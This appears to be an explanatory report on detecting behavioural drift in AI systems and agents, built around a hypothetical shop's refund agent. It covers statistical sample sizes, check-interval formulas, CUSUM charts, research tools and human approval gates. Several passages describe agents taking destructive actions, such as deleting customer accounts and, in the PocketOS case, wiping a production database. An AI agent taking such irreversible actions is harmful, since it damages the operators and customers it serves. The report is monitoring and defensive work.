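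### How many runs does it take?

The number of runs for each version depends on the old success rate p₁ and the new one p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a fall from 95% to 93%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0651 = 0.1126 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so each version needs about 2,200 runs.

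| Fall in success | Runs per version | Cost at $5 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 138 | $690 |
| 95% to 90% | 432 | $2,160 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,210 | $11,050 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,155 | $40,775 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many runs, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15. Short runs can be much cheaper. Those in the AgentAssay experiments averaged about a third of a cent, so 2,210 would cost about $6.

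If the shop has kept traces from the old version, only the new version needs new runs. A one-sided test, which checks only for falls, needs about 1,740 runs instead of 2,210. A fixed set of tasks may also need fewer runs, because tasks that the agent always passes add no random variation. But the result then applies only to those tasks, so running 50 tasks 44 times each provides little evidence about customer requests that the set leaves out.

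### What AgentAssay saves

AgentAssay reduces the number of runs mainly by checking the evidence after each run and stopping once the results clearly favour either "no regression" or "regression", using a method called the sequential probability ratio test. In Bhardwaj's experiments with four models and three kinds of agent, this cut the average check from 100 runs to 22 and lowered costs by 78%.

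A second technique summarizes each trace as a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including tool frequencies, run length, errors, recoveries and cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs. Adding fingerprints lowered the number of runs only slightly, to about 20, and brought the savings to almost 80%. Because these savings come from making fewer runs, token use should fall by a similar share.

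Every run in this comparison succeeded, which makes the evidence much weaker. The sequential test stops early when an agent never fails, so every check ended after the same 22 runs. In the paper's example of an agent with a 90% success rate, a fixed test needs about 109 runs. The sequential test needs about 52 if nothing has changed and 34 if success has fallen to 80%, which is roughly half to two thirds fewer runs.

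The paper reports that fingerprints detected 86% of behavioural changes and pass/fail tests detected none. But the success rate never fell, so the pass/fail tests had no decline to detect. Bhardwaj leaves tests with deliberately damaged agents to future work, so the 86% doesn't show how well fingerprints detect harmful drift. Elsewhere, the paper gives the figure as 79% or 80%.

AgentAssay claims a 100% saving from analysing existing traces instead of running the agent again. This works for checking rules, but a new version has no traces until someone runs it. Bhardwaj acknowledges that existing traces alone can't show whether a new version is worse.

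Production traces are more useful for detecting unannounced changes. If a provider replaces the model on Tuesday, Wednesday's traces will come from the new one. The shop can compare them with last week's without using extra tokens, though the new model will have handled real refunds by then. The shop would also have to allow for differences between the two weeks' customers.

### Which tasks should run first?

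An average over the whole suite can rise while one group of tasks gets worse. Suppose late returns make up 5% of the shop's cases, and the agent's accuracy on them falls from 90% to 70%. That lowers overall accuracy by only one point, and a small improvement on ordinary returns would hide the drop.

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, look for such groups with a limited budget. They used a coding agent on 500 software-repair tasks, and their method works as follows:

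1. Run the old version on every task and extract ten measures, mostly from the traces. These include the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent returns to the same file.
2. Divide the tasks into small groups, of 5 to 19 tasks in these experiments. Within each group, the agent should have behaved similarly and either solved almost every task or failed almost every one.
3. After a change, run one to four tasks from each group on the new version.
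4. Use the changes in failures and behaviour to rank the groups by how likely they are to have become worse, then test the highest-ranked groups more thoroughly.

With 52 groups, the third step takes between 52 and 208 runs instead of 500. Muse and colleagues tried this on four changes, for which they also had full results:

| Change | Success before | Success after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
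| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for tool calls | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes raised overall success, but some groups of tasks got worse each time. Part of this is probably chance. Muse and colleagues counted a group as worse if its failure rate rose at all, so one extra failure was enough. The old version had solved every task in many groups, so those groups could not improve. Rerunning the old version would probably have made some groups look worse too.

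CASPER found the worsened groups sooner than a random order did across all four changes. However, a random order is a weak baseline, and the experiments cover only software repair. A simpler version could still help the shop, which could sort its test cases into late returns, damaged goods, exchanges and disputed claims, and include some of each in every quick test.

### Rare and severe actions

Averages are almost useless for detecting an action that is rare but very harmful. Suppose an update makes the refund agent delete a customer's account in one run out of 1,000, and overall success falls from 95.0% to 94.9%. By the sample-size formula, detecting that fall would take about 750,000 runs per version.

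Counting the deletions directly is much easier, but the shop would need about 3,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one. If it ran 300 and saw none, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

Targeted tests create situations in which the action is more likely. For example, a customer might write "remove all my details from this order", which the agent could misread as a request to delete the account. If the agent makes this mistake in 10% of such runs, 50 runs have a 99.5% chance of revealing it. If it makes the mistake in 1 in 1,000 ordinary runs, 50 of those would have about a 5% chance. The targeted test doesn't measure how often the agent will delete accounts in normal use, but it can show the shop that the problem exists.

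A targeted test covers only situations that somebody thought of. For actions that should never happen, the shop also needs a pre-execution check, which is a rule or human approval that applies before a call takes effect. The shop could block account deletion entirely, or remove the deletion tool if the agent never needs it.

Blocked calls are useful evidence of drift. If the agent tried to delete an account twice last year and nine times this week, something has probably changed, even if every call was blocked and no customer lost an account. A single attempt deserves attention before the number is statistically significant because, as Bhardwaj points out, one violation in a genuine trace proves that the agent can break the rule.

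### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index for systems of several agents that work together. The index combines 12 components, in four groups, into a single number, which some operators may prefer to a dozen separate charts.

| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | 30% | Similarity of outputs in meaning; similarity of written reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
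| Use of tools | 25% | Tool frequencies; order of calls; argument values |
| Coordination between agents | 25% | Agreement on decisions; messages needed to hand over a task; how closely agents keep to their roles |
| Limits on behaviour | 20% | Variation in output length; new kinds of error; how often people have to correct the system |

Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three components in each group, multiplies each average by the group's weight, and adds the results. Each window covers 50 interactions, and an index below 0.75 for three windows in a row triggers an alarm.

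Combining the measures into one index can hide the one that matters. If all three tool components fell to 0 while everything else stayed at 1, the index would be exactly 0.75, which isn't low enough to trigger an alarm, even though the agents could be using completely different tools in a different order. The index also has no component for rule violations or for the final state of the affected system. The coordination group wouldn't apply to the shop's single refund agent.

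Rath reports that task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. Both figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows with assumed behaviour for GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, so they don't show how often deployed agents drift or how much their success falls when they do. The paper's limitations section describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services, which could lead readers to mistake the simulated results for field measurements.

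Rath compared simulated systems with an index above 0.85 to different systems with an index below 0.70, so the two percentages don't show how the same systems changed over time. Since the index includes new errors and human corrections, a system that fails often would tend to score low anyway. The simulation also assumes that the models stay the same while their interaction histories grow, so it doesn't test whether the index would detect a provider's update to a model.

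## How often should each kind of system be checked?

How often the shop should run its regression suite depends on what a run costs, how often drift begins, and how much harm the drift does each day. Running the suite daily finds drift quickly but costs much more than running it yearly, which can leave the agent paying wrong refunds for months.

### The interval formula

Suppose the shop runs the suite every T days, and each run has a probability s of detecting drift that has already begun. Drift can begin at any moment between two runs, so the next run is T/2 days away on average. Detection takes 1/s runs on average, which adds 1/s − 1 full intervals. The mean detection delay is therefore

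T/2 + T × (1/s − 1) = T × (1/s − 1/2)

For example, if the shop checks every 10 days and each check catches drift half the time, the mean delay is 15 days.

Now let K be the cost of a check, r the number of times drift begins per day, and h the daily harm, as before. The average cost per day is

K/T + r × h × T × (1/s − 1/2)

Here K/T is the cost of checking, and the rest is the harm that drift does before a check finds it. A longer interval lowers the cost of checking and raises the harm. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

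T = √(K / (r × h × (1/s − 1/2)))

If every check detects drift, s is 1 and the formula becomes

T = √(2K / (r × h))

Because of the square root, a system with 100 times the daily harm needs checks only 10 times as often.

Suppose a check costs $50 and drift begins 0.86 times a year, the rate of suspected endpoint changes in the log-probability study. That is 0.00236 times a day. The question-answering tool's drift costs $10 a day and the refund agent's costs $800, so the intervals are

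√(2 × 50 / (0.00236 × 10)) ≈ 65 days for the question-answering tool

√(2 × 50 / (0.00236 × 800)) ≈ 7 days for the agent

At these intervals, checks and undetected drift together cost about $560 a year for the question-answering tool and $5,000 for the agent. If the shop checked the agent every 65 days too, the agent's total would rise to about $22,700. If it checked the question-answering tool every week, that tool's total would rise to about $2,600, nearly all of it spent on checks.

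The shop doesn't have to get the interval exactly right. Checking twice or half as often as is optimal raises the total by only 25%. An estimate of h that is four times too high halves the interval, so it also raises the total by only 25%.

### Where the formula comes from

Reliability engineers have long studied the same problem in machines that can fail without anyone noticing. Kaio and Osaki (1988) describe the trade-off between the cost of frequent inspections and the cost of a longer breakdown. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* minimizes the sum of the two costs and gives an explicit solution for a loss proportional to how long the failure lasts. For checks spaced T apart, *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* derives a mean time of T/2 from a failure to the next check, using the approximation that a failure is equally likely at any point between two checks.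 *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* extends the problem to tests that can miss a failure.

The simple formula makes several assumptions that may not hold for an AI system:

- Drift begins at random, at a constant average rate, and rarely more than once between checks.
- It does the same amount of harm every day until a check finds it, and then the harm stops.
- Each check has the same chance of finding it, whatever the earlier checks found.
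- Checks take no time and never raise false alarms.
- Nobody discovers the drift in any other way.

If the rate of unannounced changes varies, the shop can apply the formula to each period separately. For example, if a provider is about to launch a new model and unannounced changes become four times as likely for a month, the shop should check twice as often that month.

A more elaborate schedule may not be worth the effort. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that simple rules for inspecting a single component, such as regular intervals or a fixed threshold on the probability of failure, have performed about as well as strategies from much more complex optimization. Those results may not apply to hosted models, though, because they are for structures that wear out, and a hosted model changes when somebody changes it.

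### Six systems, one formula

In the next table, each check still costs $50, the rate is still 0.86 a year, and every check is assumed to detect drift. The harm figures are again invented.

| System | Harm per day | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that labels incoming messages | $5 | 92 days |
| Question-answering tool for returns | $10 | 65 days |
| Agent that looks up sales figures for managers | $40 | 33 days |
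| Agent that issues store credit | $200 | 15 days |
| Agent that refunds money | $800 | 7 days |
| Question-answering tool for medical advice | $20,000 | 1.5 days |

The medical tool only produces text, but it needs checks about 60 times as often as the agent that labels messages. Whether a system is an agent affects how often it needs checks only by changing h.

However, a medical check could cost much more than $50 if doctors have to read the answers. At $2,000 per check, the interval would be about nine days. The shop could run a cheap automatic test every day or two and have doctors review answers less often.

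The other inputs matter too. Here is the refund agent again, with one assumption changed at a time (the last two rows change both the cost and s):

| Assumption | Interval |
|---|---|
| As in the original example | 7 days |
| Each check finds drift only half the time | 4 days |
| Only one endpoint change in four does any harm | 15 days |
| The model changes as often as "deepseek-chat" did, about 6 times a year | 3 days |
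| A check costs $6 and finds drift 80% of the time | 2 days |
| A check costs $11,050 and finds drift 80% of the time | 88 days |

The last two rows show the cost of running the agent 2,210 times, the number of runs needed to detect a fall in success from 95% to 93% with 80% power. The totals differ because each run costs a fraction of a cent in one row and $5 in the other. A team with an expensive agent may therefore have to leave long gaps between full checks and rely on cheaper signals in between, such as tool counts from production traces.

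The shop should also consider whether someone would notice the drift without scheduled checks. If complaints ended it after 34 days, the time Anthropic took to reverse the change in reasoning effort, the refund agent's drift would cost about $23,400 a year with no scheduled checks. Weekly checks at $50 would then pay for themselves, but the $11,050 checks wouldn't, because even at the best interval the total would be about $91,000.

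Waiting for complaints about the question-answering tool would cost about $290 a year, compared with $560 for checks every 65 days. So a low-stakes tool may not need scheduled checks if its users reliably report problems. The refund agent's customers would be much less reliable at reporting them.

### When more frequent checks don't help

Checking more often helps only if a later check can find what an earlier one missed. A suite with no late returns will miss a change in late returns whether it runs weekly or hourly, so the shop would have to add those cases.

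The formula also leaves out the harm done between finding the drift and fixing it. The Claude Code engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the caching bug. If the refund agent kept running during a week-long investigation, it would do another $5,600 of harm, while the 3.6 days that drift goes undiscovered on average with weekly checks cost about $2,900. A tested way to switch back to the old prompt or model, or to pause refunds, could therefore save more than extra checks would.

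The formula also doesn't give the true value of r. An operator with many systems can estimate it from experience. A Federal Railroad Administration report describes a procedure in which inspectors check every unit of equipment once, count the failures, and use that count to calculate the next inspection interval. In simulations, the procedure was useful for populations of more than 100 units when inspectors found that less than 1% had failed. A company with hundreds of similar agents could try something like this, but the shop has only one refund agent. At 0.86 changes a year, the shop would need many years to estimate its own rate.

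### Checking by number of actions

A fast agent can do a lot of damage in a week. In the example, drift costs an average of $0.80 per action (0.02 × 0.8 × $50). If the shop is willing to lose at most $5,000 to drift between checks, it can allow 6,250 actions between them. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day reaches that limit in about six days, while one that handles 1,000 a minute takes about six minutes.

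Whether to schedule checks by days or by actions depends partly on the source of the drift. A provider's decision to change a model doesn't depend on how many boots the shop sells, so if a sale brings ten times as many refunds, h rises tenfold but r stays the same. The best interval then falls from 7.3 days to 2.3. Checking every 7,300 actions would shorten the interval to less than a day, which is more often than the formula justifies but safer than continuing to check once a week.

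Drift in stored memory is different because the agent may add a note after every case. Both r and h are then proportional to the number of actions per day, v. By the formula, T is proportional to 1/v, so v × T, the number of actions between checks, is the same in busy and quiet weeks. The natural schedule for an agent with memory is therefore a check after a fixed number of actions.

### Testing after a known change

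The rate of 0.86 a year covers changes that nobody announced to the customer. If the shop edits its own system prompt, adds a tool or switches models, it can run the suite before the change goes live.

The formula also shows when this is worth the money. Suppose a known change has a probability q of causing drift. If the shop waits for the next scheduled check, the expected harm is q × h × T/2. An immediate test costs K, so it pays for itself if

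q > 2K / (h × T)

The threshold is 1.7% for the refund agent and 15% for the question-answering tool. The question-answering tool probably doesn't need an immediate check after someone corrects a spelling mistake in its prompt, but it does need one after a switch to a new model.

Playtech's *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un* reports an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI projects at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous 12 months, 47% of their organizations had replaced the model in a production system while keeping the application around it. In 45% of these replacements, performance fell, the company had to rework part of the application, or it went back to the old model. These figures are self-reported, and some companies presumably found the problems before customers did, but 45% is still far above both thresholds.

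Of the surveyed companies that replaced a model, 70% needed at least several weeks of additional technical work, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% described the replacement as almost effortless.

An existing test suite makes this easier. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Kimberly Bloomston of the software company 6sense says the company evaluates each new agent in seven areas, with pass-or-fail tests and full traces. She says these tests let the company check a replacement model for regressions instead of taking it on faith.

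However, testing only after known changes leaves a gap, because a provider's silent update wouldn't trigger a test. Forrester's *please test your ai agents like at all* notes that companies often run regression tests only after a noteworthy change. An inexpensive change test can fill part of this gap if the shop runs the full suite whenever the endpoint's outputs change. Engineers monitor structures with sensors in the same way, and a reading above a threshold can trigger an inspection. The shop would still need scheduled checks for changes that start in its tools or the agent's memory.

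### Actions that need a check before they happen

No schedule of checks can prevent a one-off severe action. PocketOS lost its production database and backups in nine seconds, so even a check every minute would probably have come too late. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave IT Brew another example, in which a pricing agent lowers a price and the company sells 10,000 items before anyone expects it.

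The interval formula is also misleading for such actions because it spreads the harm evenly over time. An average loss of $800 a day could mean 16 wrong $50 refunds a day or one $1 million disaster every few years. Weekly checks would limit the wrong refunds, but the disaster would be over before the next check.

A pre-execution check can stop such an action. An interview from the IEEE Computer Society recommends three layers of protection for agents. Access rules determine which tools the agent can use and when. A sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time, memory and system access, contains the damage if something goes wrong. Further checks look for destructive actions, such as deleting large amounts of data.

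Besides blocking account deletion, the shop could send claims above $500 to an employee and hold refunds until the evening. If the agent normally issues 400 refunds a day and has queued 700 by six o'clock, someone can investigate before any money leaves. The shop can then cancel any wrong refunds, which would be hard to recover once paid. Version control similarly lets people undo changes to files, which is why TechRadar's opinion piece *When AI agents go rogue* recommends it.

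Human approval is worthwhile when it saves more on average than the reviewer's time costs. If an action is wrong with probability p, a wrong action costs c, and the reviewer catches a share g of the wrong ones, each approval saves p × g × c on average. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 account deletions is wrong and costs $5,000 to sort out. A reviewer who catches 60% of them, about the rate in Yan's study, saves $3 per approval, while ten seconds of the reviewer's time costs about ten cents. If a wrong deletion cost only $50, approval would save three cents and wouldn't be worth it.

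But the same reviewer still misses 40% of the wrong deletions, so approval alone is weak protection against an action that must never happen. In TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, Shadman Zafar, who runs an investment firm, calls human approval "the French fries of AI governance", meaning a comfort food that companies choose over the harder work of designing proper controls. That is too dismissive of cases like the one above, where a ten-cent review saves $3. For the worst actions, though, it is better to set a fixed rule or not give the agent the tool at all, because reviewers get tired.

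The shop has to test these protections too. A careless edit to the harness can remove a permission rule without anyone noticing. After every edit, the shop can send a forbidden call in a test copy of its systems and check that the rule blocks it. It can also test its employees by occasionally adding an obviously wrong refund to the queue and cancelling it if someone approves it.

### Why hourly tests cause so many false alarms

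If checks were free and always right, the shop could run them constantly. The log-probability test is almost free, at about 14 cents a year for hourly checks. With K that low, the formula gives an interval of about six minutes for the refund agent, even if the test could detect every kind of drift.

False alarms make this impractical. A test with a 5% threshold raises an alarm in 5% of checks even if nothing has changed. Run hourly, it produces

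24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms per day

or 438 a year. At 0.86 real changes a year, there would be about 500 false alarms for every real one, and employees would soon stop looking into them.

Adding a × F to K in the formula accounts for this cost, where a is the chance of a false alarm per check and F is the cost of investigating one. If an investigation costs $20, a 5% false-alarm rate adds $1 to every check, and the best interval grows from six minutes to about one day. If the false-alarm rate were 1 in 10,000, false alarms would add only a fifth of a cent per check, and the best interval would be about an hour. Hourly tests therefore make sense only with a much stricter threshold than the usual 5%, but a stricter threshold misses smaller changes.

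Another option is to repeat the test after an alarm and investigate only if the next result is also positive. If the two results are independent, two false alarms in a row have a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Hourly tests would then trigger a needless investigation about once every 17 days instead of more than once a day, and waiting for confirmation would delay a real investigation by only an hour or two. But the results may not be independent. If a busy server caused the first false alarm, it will probably still be busy an hour later.

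### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

A strict threshold on each day's result can miss a small, lasting change for weeks. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart keeps a running total of deviations, so several slightly bad days in a row can raise an alarm even if none would alone.

Suppose the shop gives the agent 100 test cases every day and it normally fails five. The standard deviation, a measure of the usual day-to-day variation, is about 2.2 failures. Each day, the shop updates the total like this:

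new total = old total + today's failures − 6, but never less than 0

The shop subtracts 6 rather than 5 so that the total tends to fall under normal conditions. This allowance of one failure is about half a standard deviation. A day with three failures lowers the total by three, and a day with eight raises it by two. The shop investigates if the total goes above 9, which is about four standard deviations.

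Here is a week after an update that adds about two failures per 100 cases:

| Day | Failures | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | +1 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | +3 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | +1 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | +2 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | +3 | 12 |

The total passes 9 on day 7. A rule that tested each day separately, with about the same number of false alarms, would need around 11 failures in one day to raise an alarm, so it would have raised none this week.

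The next table compares the two methods for a rise of one standard deviation, or about two extra failures a day. The figures are standard ones for normally distributed results. Failure counts are slightly lopsided, so the shop would get false alarms somewhat more often than the table shows.

| Method | Alarm threshold, in standard deviations | Days between false alarms | Days to detect the change |
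|---|---|---|---|
| Each day separately | 2.75 | 336 | 25 |
| CUSUM | 4 | 336 | 8.4 |
| Each day separately | 3.07 | 930 | 52 |
| CUSUM | 5 | 930 | 10.4 |

With one false alarm in 336 days, CUSUM finds the change about 17 days sooner. At $800 a day, that prevents more than $13,000 of harm. CUSUM's advantage is much smaller for large, sudden failures. If the agent failed 40 of the 100 cases, both methods would raise an alarm the same day.

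A higher CUSUM threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting drift. Raising it from 4 to 5 avoids about 0.7 false alarms a year but adds two days to the delay. For the refund agent, at 0.86 drifts a year, the added delay costs the shop about $1,400 a year. The higher threshold is worth it only if a false alarm costs more than about $2,000, for example because the shop stops all refunds during each investigation. For the question-answering tool, the break-even cost is about $25 per false alarm.

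Each run costs the same with CUSUM as without it. At a third of a cent per run, 100 cases a day cost about 33 cents, but at $5 per run they cost $500. The shop could also apply CUSUM to something it already records, such as the number of blocked calls or of refunds that employees reverse.

### Do any official rules set a frequency?

NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring does not set a frequency. Rao and colleagues held three workshops with more than 250 participants in total and reviewed 87 papers, and they list how often to monitor as an open question. Participants asked whether checks should run on a schedule or be triggered by events, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also disagreed or were unsure about whether monitoring should depend on risk, as the interval formula assumes.

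The workshops support the formula's other main assumption, that the cost of checking matters. Participants named cost as a reason organizations may avoid monitoring, particularly for long agent tasks. They also wanted thresholds for how far a system can deviate from a baseline before triggering a review or correction, which a CUSUM chart provides.

The EU AI Act doesn't set an interval either. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risk. Companies that use such a system will have to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. Providers will generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, but the Act sets no deadline for discovering one. A system that scores people's creditworthiness would normally count as high-risk, but the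 shop's refund agent probably wouldn't.

Regulated companies may have other reasons to retest. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) says that in fields such as healthcare, a significant shift in a product's behaviour may require a new assessment or even a notice to the regulator.

Practitioners in late 2026 mostly talk about testing after a trigger or continuously, rather than at fixed intervals. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) collects the views of seven technology leaders, and its headline advice is to retest when the model changes. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) summarizes a panel on agents in production that discussed the need to evaluate models continuously. "Continuous" could mean every hour or every release, so an operator still has to choose how often to test.

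The Gulf News opinion piece *The hidden risk of AI agents* argues that a good result from an old test can be more dangerous than a bad one, because it reassures people about a system that has since changed. It also cites a survey, commissioned by a party connected to the article, in which only 34% of more than 800 risk and IT leaders said their organizations keep a formal inventory of AI models. If that figure is roughly right, many companies would have trouble following the advice to retest after a change, because they don't have a complete list of the models they use.

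### A schedule for five kinds of system

There is no official frequency, but the table below is a reasonable starting point. Every system should also go through its regression suite before a known change that could plausibly affect its behaviour and after a confirmed alarm from the change test.

| System | Change test | Scheduled regression suite | Before an answer or action takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
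| Low-stakes answers | Daily | Every two months, or none if users reliably report problems | No extra check |
| High-stakes answers | Hourly | Every day or two, plus expert review of a sample about every nine days | An expert reads the answers that could do the most harm |
| Read-only agents | Daily | Monthly | Limits on which records the agent can open |
| Agents with reversible effects | Hourly | Every two weeks or 15,000 actions, whichever comes first | Spending limits, and saved copies the agent can't change |
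| Agents with irreversible effects | Hourly | Every week or 7,000 actions, whichever comes first | A fixed rule or informed approval for each irreversible action; no tools the agent doesn't need |

The change-test column is partly based on evidence. The study of 189 endpoints measured how often outputs change and showed that hourly tests are affordable. The choice between daily and hourly tests is based on reasoning that assumes a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000.

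The suite intervals are also reasoned estimates, calculated with the formula from invented costs and a measured rate of changes that may or may not be harmful. An operator should replace those costs with its own. For example, if a wrong refund cost the shop $200 instead of $50, the shop would need to check every three or four days instead of weekly. The advice to test known changes has better support, because the VentureBeat survey found problems in nearly half of model replacements.

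The evidence for the last column is mixed. Reviewers in the experiments described earlier missed between 40% and 95% of the actions they should have stopped, which is a good reason to prefer a fixed rule where one is possible. However, none of those experiments involved drift, and a rule can block only the actions that someone thought to forbid.
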